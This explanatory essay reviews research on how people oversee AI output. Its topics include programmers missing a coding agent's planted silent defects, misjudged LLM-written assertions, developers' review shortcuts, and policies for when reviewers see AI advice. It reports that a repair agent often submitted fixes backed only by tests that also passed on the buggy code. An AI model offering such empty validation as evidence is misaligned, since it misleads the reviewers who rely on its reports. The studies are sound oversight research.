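The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to build six small features, such as a function that adds up what each member of a club owes. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Before handing in a feature, they had to get it through a set of "pre-merge checks" whose contents they could not see. According to the instructions, these checks tested only the basics, so code could pass them and still break a requirement or fail on an unusual input.

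Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect for another (it was wrong but passed the checks), and failed the checks for the third, with a comment explaining the problem. The order of these cases varied between participants but stayed the same across each person's two rounds. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done.

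Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways:

- *Perceived oversight* is people's own assessment of their checking. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
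- *Effective oversight* is whether the person found and fixed the seeded defect.

None of these directly measures whether participants thought they had seen enough evidence, because nobody asked them. But participants chose when to hand in their code, so a high confidence rating at that point suggests they thought they had.

### A refund that should bring the total to zero

In the billing task, the function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds. The table uses invented amounts to show what four possible tests would reveal.

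| Entries for one member | Right total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge, plus a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge, $50 refund | $0 | $50 |
| $50 charge, $20 refund | $30 | $50 |

The test with a cancelled charge is sensible, since cancellations are one of the requirements, but the faulty code passes it. Any test with a refund exposes the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues give the example of a refund equal to the charge, which makes the error easy to see because a member who got all their money back should not have a balance of $50. With a longer list of charges and refunds, a participant would have to work out the right total by hand to notice the error.

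The billing defect was the easiest of the six silent defects to catch. The other five were just as simple to describe, but participants caught some of them far less often.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
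| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops members from any second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

In the conflicts task, a single test with one class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 would have exposed the fault. Eleven of the 12 participants handed in the code without fixing it, and average confidence was about the same as on tasks where people did much better.

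### Where the checking broke down

Participants caught 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. To see where participants went wrong on the rest, Dissanayake and colleagues traced each task through the stages in the table. The last column shows the share of tasks at the previous stage that reached the stage in that row.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
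|---|---|---|
| All silent defects | 71 | |
| The participant did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 | 92% |
| The checking addressed a risk in the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| It produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects outside this sequence, at least one of them by inspecting and editing the code directly.

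Participants failed most often, by far, when choosing what to check. In 23 tasks, their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code without naming anything specific. In five more, they tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered. A manager who judged oversight by counting extra checks would have approved of it in 65 of the 71 tasks, although participants handed in faulty code in more than half of those.

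In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. This is the same "looking but not seeing" as in the earlier research on prescribing, except that these participants had designed the test themselves.

Deciding whether a check was generic or relevant takes judgment. One researcher classified all the participants' messages to the agent, and a second independently classified about a quarter of them, agreeing 75% of the time. Participants may also have reasoned about the code in ways a log couldn't record. The counts of fixed and unfixed defects don't have this problem.

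Because the experiment had no group that wrote the code without an agent, it can't show whether the agent made people less careful or how many of these faults they would have put into their own code.

### Confidence and time

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught the defect than when they missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

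High confidence was fairly reasonable across the experiment as a whole. If participants ended up with correct code on nearly all the other tasks, about 80% of their submissions were correct. But their confidence ratings did not reliably distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

Self-rated skill in Python was a better predictor of how many of the silent defects participants fixed. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

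Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But some of the extra time must have come after they found the defect, when they had to repair it and test the repair. Time is also a poor guide to success across different tasks. People spent longer on the conflicts task (8.7 minutes), where almost everyone failed, than on billing (6.1 minutes), where most succeeded.

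The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of these measurements reliably separated the defects people caught from those they missed.

### Feeling more thorough than usual

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence ratings, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each participant's ratings across tasks. Participants tended to rate themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than usual (a correlation of 0.26) or ran the code more often than usual (0.16). Those who generally rated themselves as more thorough than other participants did not spend significantly longer or run the code significantly more often.

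This can happen because people use rating scales differently. Suppose one programmer tests every requirement and rates their own checking a 3, while another glances at the code and rates theirs a 4. Comparing the two ratings would wrongly suggest that the second programmer checked more carefully. But if the first programmer's rating drops to 2 on the next task, that programmer has probably checked less than before.

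Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Ten gave it the higher rating, four rated both the same and one gave it the lower rating. However, participants rated themselves after finishing the task, so finding the bug may have raised their ratings. This is less likely to explain the correlations with time and test runs, which include tasks with no defect, but those correlations are weak. Reviewers who feel less thorough than usual have some reason to look again, but a rule that accepts any work rated 4 or above would mostly favor reviewers who rate themselves generously.

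### What changed after feedback

Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their results. The share of tasks on which they did some extra checking barely changed, from 92% to 91%.

The programmers got better at recognising defects that their checks had exposed, doing so in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the increases in recognised and fixed defects were statistically significant, but the increases in the share of tasks with relevant checking (from 50% to 63%) and with revealing evidence (from 42% to 57%) were not.

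Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second, but participants were right much more often in the second round. The gap between confidence and accuracy must therefore have narrowed. Dissanayake and colleagues nevertheless conclude that feedback did not improve calibration, which is true in the sense that participants did not lower their ratings after learning that they had handed in faulty code. Participants' ratings also still differed little between the defects they had caught and those they had missed.

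Everyone received feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The feedback also gave participants reason to expect a planted fault among the next three features. After failing a task that had seemed to go well, one participant suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second round. Programmers at work would not usually get such a warning.

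### After a visible failure

Contrary to their expectation, Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall sign that people looked harder at what the agent produced after its code failed the checks. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

The results looked different when the researchers separated the later tasks by timing. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came straight after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful briefly and that one success is enough to undo this. Their explanation fits what people said in the interviews.

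The evidence for this is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The two groups also shared only two tasks, equipment and waitlist. The difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but with so few results the adjustment can't fully separate timing from difficulty. The published counts are also off by one, since 12 and 1 make 13, but 40% of 35 tasks is 14.

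A fading effect also doesn't explain why the second group did so badly. If the extra care had worn off, they should have gone back to catching about 39% of defects, as people did before the visible failure, but they caught 9%. The 50% success rate straight after a failure is only modestly above 39%, so most of the contrast comes from the poor results of six people. A success after a failure may make people less careful than they were to begin with, but those six may also have been weaker programmers or had bad luck.

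The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because half of the tasks in that group came from the second round, after everyone had seen the agent fail visibly in the first. To settle the question, researchers would need to test many more participants, placing the same silent defects at different distances from a visible failure.

### Judging one line of code

Fixing a defect takes several skills, so a simpler task helps show whether people can recognise faulty code at all. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about what the function should return, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They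 could assume the function itself was correct.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a 0-to-5 scale, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

The programmers mostly had trouble telling the two kinds of assertion apart, and a tendency to accept whatever the AI wrote only partly explains their errors. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, these rates imply a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.6 and a criterion (*c*) of about 0.3, so people leaned towards accepting. But a reviewer with the same sensitivity and no leaning would still have been right only about 62% of the time on both kinds of assertion.

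In the most lopsided example, the function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but kept duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, although a single well-chosen input would have settled the question, as a refund would have in the billing task.

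When ten other developers thought aloud while judging assertions, they often looked for an input that would break one, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone who finds a faulty line plausible may never try the test that would expose it.

This experiment also helps interpret the longer times in *Looks Fine to Me*. Programmers took 123 seconds on average to identify an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. They did not have to repair anything, so the difference suggests that noticing a fault itself takes time.

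Some of the assertions came with a comment that explained them in plain English. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exactly right. Programmers did worst with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions, although they could see the assertion and could have noticed the omission. They were right 54% of the time with these comments, significantly less often than with exact ones, and were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). An incomplete account also went with higher confidence in the school-merger experiment.

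Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers judged assertions more accurately than less experienced ones, but skill seemed to matter in the agent experiment. The tasks differ, and both results are uncertain. The assertions and comments came from older OpenAI models, mainly GPT-3.5. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot.

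### How developers say they review agents

Developers in ordinary work can choose what to delegate and how closely to check it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identified four kinds of oversight from interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Developers set limits before giving an agent any work, for example by listing things it must never delete. They plan the task with the agent and split it into small pieces. They can watch the agent as it works, though these developers rarely did. They review the result afterwards.

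Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and there was a lot of it. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Many used shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
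- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. That describes the workload fairly, but a necessary shortcut can still miss a fault. For instance, an agent's plan could correctly include subtracting refunds even if its code then ignores them.

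*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and 99 survey responses, gives a more reassuring picture. It reports that experienced developers plan the work, supervise agents closely and keep them away from complex tasks and core business logic, rather than "vibe coding" (letting an AI write software while paying little attention to the code). It also notes that they do not always read the code. The two accounts are compatible because developers can tightly control what an agent is asked to do and still rely on shortcuts when reviewing its code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) identifies another demand on developers, which is to keep understanding a program as agents write more of it.

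None of this research measured how many faults the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews also rely on people's own accounts of their checking, which in *Looks Fine to Me* did little to show who had actually checked more.

### What a passing test establishes

Relying on tests is the easiest shortcut to evaluate. *Decided or Open?* (2026) notes that tests can show that an AI-written repair is wrong, but not that it is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the agent's first versions were correct, a third were silently wrong and a third failed the checks. Passing still raised the chance that the code was correct from one in three to one in two, because it ruled out the visible failures, but it could not distinguish correct code from code with a silent defect.

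Agents also write and choose their own tests. Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much these tests establish in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*. In their example, an agent has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. It changes the code, then tests that the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the repair, so it gives no evidence that the bug is gone.

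The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each of 110 repairs to real software several times. Whenever one of the agent's tests passed, they ran the same test on the original, buggy code. Of the 2,548 passing tests they could compare, 46% also passed on the buggy code. In 24% of the runs without any intervention, the agent submitted a repair when its only passing tests were ones that also passed on the buggy code.

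In some runs, the researchers told the agent whether each passing test also passed on the buggy code. Of these runs, 14% ended with only uninformative passes, compared with 21% of runs in which the agent received a general reminder to consider what its tests covered. Repairs succeeded about as often in both groups (67% against 66%). Better tests could still help a human reviewer, because the kind of evidence a run produced helped predict whether its repair would succeed.

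A reviewer can therefore ask whether a test failed before the repair. If it did, the test can detect at least part of the bug, though this doesn't show that it can detect other faults. Some of these tests are also too closely tied to the agent's own solution. Of the tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's repair, 27% also failed on the fix written by the software's developers. A new feature, such as the billing function, has no earlier version to test, so a reviewer has to go through the requirements and check which ones the tests leave out.

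Even tests that the agent did not write can miss much of what a reviewer cares about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of real software projects to review agents' repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer would. Maintainers may also reject code that works, so the figure does not measure how often the repairs contained hidden bugs.

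## Who should decide when a reviewer sees more information

When programmers missed a coding agent's silent defects, their most common mistake was in choosing what to check. Software could make some of these choices for them by deciding when a reviewer sees more evidence. Whether software should do this depends on whether it or the reviewer can better predict when the evidence will help.

### When a further fact is worth showing

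The value of information (VoI) is the reviewer's expected error without a piece of information minus the expected error with it. If *r*₀ is the error rate without the information and *r*₁ the error rate with it,

VoI = *r*₀ − *r*₁

Suppose an insurer's reviewers handle equal numbers of three kinds of claim, and the insurer can show them an AI's assessment of any claim. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Error without the assessment | Error with it | Value of information |
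|---|---|---|---|
| Car damage | 30% | 12% | +18 points |
| Lost luggage | 10% | 14% | −4 points |
| Water damage | 45% | 43% | +2 points |

If the insurer can afford assessments for only one kind of claim, it should choose car damage, where they lower the error rate by 18 points. Choosing water damage because reviewers make the most mistakes there would lower the rate for those claims by only 2 points. Reviewers should not see assessments for lost luggage, even if the assessments are free. Showing every assessment lowers the average error rate from 28.3% to 23%, but leaving out those for luggage lowers it to 21.7%.

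The assessment can do harm because reviewers change right answers as well as wrong ones. Of 100 luggage claims, they get 10 wrong without the assessment. If it leads them to correct 4 of those but change 8 of their 90 right answers, they end up with 14 errors. An ideal reviewer would know how unreliable the assessment is for luggage and ignore it, so for that reviewer the value of seeing it could never be negative. Real reviewers may not know how unreliable it is, or may find it hard to ignore once they have read it.

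### Learning when to disclose

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, prove that the best policy under a budget is a threshold rule. Rank the cases by value of information and disclose from the top, stopping when the budget runs out or the value reaches zero. If the budget covers a share *B* of cases, this means disclosing whenever

VoI ≥ max(0, *q*)

where *q* is the value that a share *B* of the cases exceed.

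Nobody can observe this value for a single decision, because a person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore use data from two groups, one that judged the cases unaided and one that had the information. They train a model on each group's data to predict how likely people are to get a given case wrong, then subtract one prediction from the other. The models estimate errors separately for each possible right answer, since an AI's advice might help people catch fraudulent emails but also make them reject more of the genuine ones.

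The researchers tried this on existing data from two tasks. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the extra information was an AI's verdict. Showing the verdict every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%, but accuracy was about 81% when the policy could disclose at most 30% of the verdicts. In the other task, people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and the AI supplied a short list of likely ones. Showing every list raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and accuracy was 86% when the policy could show up to 90% of them.

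The policy's advantage on emails is small, at two percentage points, or about four of the 200 emails in the test set. With a larger budget, the policy showed verdicts that it wrongly predicted would help, and accuracy fell slightly below its level with no verdicts shown. A rival policy that showed verdicts on the emails that were hardest for a classifier never did better than showing no verdicts, for the same reason that the insurer should not start with water damage.

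Learning such a policy requires many past cases with known right answers, which organisations often lack for the decisions they most want to check. The policy also predicts what will help an average reviewer, and it shows or hides all the information together instead of selecting the useful part.

### Help chosen by a policy or by the person

Giacchetta and colleagues then compared the policy with people's own requests, using 272 new participants for the emails and 273 for the photographs. Each person judged 20 items. Half the participants could ask for the AI's help when they wanted it, up to 6 or 14 times. The others received help when the policy triggered it, under the same limits.

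| Task and limit | Average requests | Times the policy gave help | Accuracy with requests | Accuracy with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, up to 6 | 3.7 | 6 | 73% | 75% |
| Photographs, up to 14 | 6.0 | 14 | 81% | 84% |
| Emails, up to 6 | 3.9 | 5 | 82% | 81% |
| Emails, up to 14 | 6.4 | 9 | 84% | 84% |

With both limits combined, people sorted photographs significantly more accurately under the policy (80% against 77%). On emails, there was no significant difference.

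The policy gave more help in every condition, so its success with photographs doesn't show that it chose better moments. With the higher limit, it gave help eight more times per person, and people got about 0.6 more photographs right out of 20. If each disclosure took substantial resources, people's own requests might have been the better choice. A third group that received the same amount of help at random moments would have separated the effect of the amount of help from the effect of its timing. Giacchetta and colleagues left this group out because they wanted to compare the two arrangements as a whole, and they had already compared the policy with random disclosure on the earlier data.

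Asking for more information is some evidence that a person feels they need it, but not asking is harder to interpret. The researchers offered £5 to each of the five most accurate participants, and told those who could make requests that ties would go to whoever had made fewer. Someone might therefore have felt unsure and still not asked. Others may have doubted that the AI could help.

People's requests matched the policy's choices only slightly more often than chance. With the lower limit, the policy would also have chosen 40% of the photographs people requested help with, compared with 30% if they had made requests at random. The corresponding figures for emails were 31% and 25%. This doesn't prove that people asked at the wrong moments, since the policy's estimates contain errors too.

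The confidence ratings suggest that people recognised when a photograph was hard. When they answered correctly, their confidence averaged between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 7 if they had asked for help and at least 6.3 if they had not. On emails, the ratings were about the same whether or not people had asked. However, people rated their confidence after seeing any help, which may have reassured them about emails they were unsure about at first.

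On both tasks, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was larger under the policy than with requests. On emails, it was 0.71 points under the policy and 0.43 with requests. This does not necessarily mean that the policy made people better at judging their own answers. If people ask for help whenever they feel unsure, the mistakes they make without help will mostly be ones they felt sure about, which narrows the gap with requests.

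### Advice that nobody asked for

People followed the AI's verdict on emails 96% of the time when they had requested it, but 85% of the time when the policy supplied it. For photographs, where following the advice meant choosing any category on the list, the rates of 93% and 91% did not differ significantly. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value information less when they did not choose to get it, and participants did report trusting the AI less on emails when the policy was in control.

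The difference could also arise without any such reaction. Suppose half of the people who see an email are unsure about it and would follow the AI's verdict 96% of the time, while the other half have made up their minds and would follow it 74% of the time. If only the unsure people ask for the verdict, 96% of those who see it would follow it, compared with 85% if everyone sees it. To separate these explanations, researchers could let people request the verdict and then randomly grant or refuse it, while also showing it to some people who had not asked.

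Lower adherence makes the policy look less useful, because the AI's verdicts were right about 94% of the time on the emails the policy selected. Giacchetta and colleagues calculated that if the AI's answer had replaced the participant's whenever the policy disclosed it, accuracy on emails would have risen from 82% to 85%. That is still not significantly better than the 83% people achieved when they made their own requests. The calculation also removes human judgment from the selected cases, so it provides little evidence about oversight. If the AI were wrong more often, people's reluctance to follow unrequested advice could protect them.

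The interface may also have affected participants. When the policy gave no help, they read that the AI system had "determined that assistance is not required". They could have taken this to mean that the email was easy, just as clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as reassurance. But the policy also withholds advice when an email is hard and the advice would mislead.

One compromise is to let the person answer first. Giacchetta and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. After a person made a first estimate, software showed a risk score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the estimate. People did better this way than when they always saw the score. This design takes into account what the particular reviewer already thinks, which the email policy ignored.

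### What makes people ask for advice

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied requests for advice on a more open-ended task. In their first experiment, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. They could click a button to get a plan written by GPT-4, but the researchers had removed an important step from it. The dinner party plan, for instance, did not mention sending invitations.

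Participants asked for the plan on 81% of events. They were more likely to ask when they had less confidence in their own planning and more confidence in the AI. Asking when one feels less able is sensible if the feeling is accurate, but self-confidence was only a weak guide to ability. In a second experiment, people whose self-confidence was one standard deviation higher wrote plans only about 3 percentage points more complete.

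In the first experiment, the step missing from the AI's plan appeared in 15% of the plans people wrote with advice and 30% of those they wrote without it. But people who asked for advice might have been worse planners to begin with, so for the second experiment Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. They also removed more steps from the AI's plans. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, and people without it included 25%. The advice therefore caused some of the omissions, but most would have happened anyway, since people working alone left out 75% of the same steps.

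Advice also made the plans more complete overall. In the second experiment, people with advice covered 56% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 44% for people without it.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people did not check the AI's plans thoroughly. They did not directly record whether people checked, but many participants seem to have copied the plans. In the first experiment, 53% of the plans people wrote after requesting advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text. The researchers had warned everyone that the AI could make mistakes and offered a $10 prize for the most complete plan of each event.

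People became more confident in the AI after seeing its advice, even when they had not chosen to see it and the advice lacked important steps. The effect on self-confidence is less clear. In the first experiment, self-confidence rose most among people who declined the advice. Colombatto and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that receiving advice increases self-confidence, but advice made no difference on average. People who began with below-average self-confidence ended the task slightly more confident than similar people who received no advice, while those who began above average ended slightly less confident.

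The button tested whether people wanted help before they had seen any. Participants could not ask the AI what its plan left out or request a second plan, so the experiment can't show how many would have asked for more after reading an incomplete plan.

### How much information people's answers contain

When people do badly with extra information, either the information was poor or they did not use it well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, separate the two by replacing the real person with an ideal decision-maker. Let *R*(*V*) be the best average score that anyone could achieve by using a signal *V*, such as an AI's prediction, and *R*(∅) the best score without any signal. The information value of *V* is

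*R*(*V*) − *R*(∅)

Information can't have negative value to an ideal decision-maker, who would ignore anything useless. The value in the insurance example is different because it depends on what real reviewers do with the information.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues. In that experiment, 5,524 people watched videos and gave the probability that each was a deepfake, a video faked with AI. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The score was 1 − (*d* − *ω*)², where *d* is the stated probability and *ω* is 1 for a fake video and 0 for a genuine one.

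Suppose half the videos are fake. Someone with no other information should always put the chance that a video is fake at 50%, which scores 0.75. If a detector labels each video "fake" or "genuine" and is right 65% of the time, the best strategy is to say 65% when the label is "fake" and 35% when it is "genuine", which scores 0.7725 on average. The detector's information value is the difference, 0.0225. A detector that was right only 35% of the time would have the same information value, because the ideal decision-maker would reverse its labels. The measure therefore captures how much someone could learn from the labels, whether or not they are right.

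Guo and colleagues used a scale on which 0% was the best score without information and 100% was the best score with everything in the data. The data consisted of people's answers before and after seeing the AI's prediction, the prediction itself, and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. On this scale, the AI's predictions scored about 65%, people's first answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%.

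Participants could have reached 65% by copying the AI's prediction. Their revised answers reached less than half of that, although they had just seen the prediction. Simple overconfidence can't explain the loss, because the ideal decision-maker would correct for it. If everyone who said 90% was right only 70% of the time, the ideal decision-maker would read 90% as 70%. But the calculation doesn't account for who gave each answer. If one person's 70% meant the same as another's 90%, the researchers would have lost some information by pooling their answers.

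The percentages also make the gap look larger than a comparison of accuracy would. With yes-or-no answers and equal numbers of fake and genuine videos, information value is the square of the distance between accuracy and 50%, so a detector with 57% accuracy would have about 22% of the information value of one with 65% accuracy. The 100% mark represents everything the researchers recorded, which may be much less than everything in the videos.

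The same method can identify what information a reviewer lacks. Guo and colleagues compare the best score possible from a person's answers alone with the best score possible from those answers plus one more signal. In the deepfake data, knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's answers than to the AI's predictions. Pointing out the flicker might therefore help people more than repeating a verdict.

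They tested a version of this idea on 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. Some participants saw how much each feature had moved the AI's estimate, and others also saw highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. The AI's help reduced the average error by 6.9 percentage points with highlights and 5.9 without. When a second AI used only features people could understand, the reduction was 5.3 points with highlights and 6.2 without. Highlights may therefore help only when the AI has enough information that the reviewer lacks. To find out whether it does, an insurer or hospital would have to collect decisions its own reviewers made without the AI.
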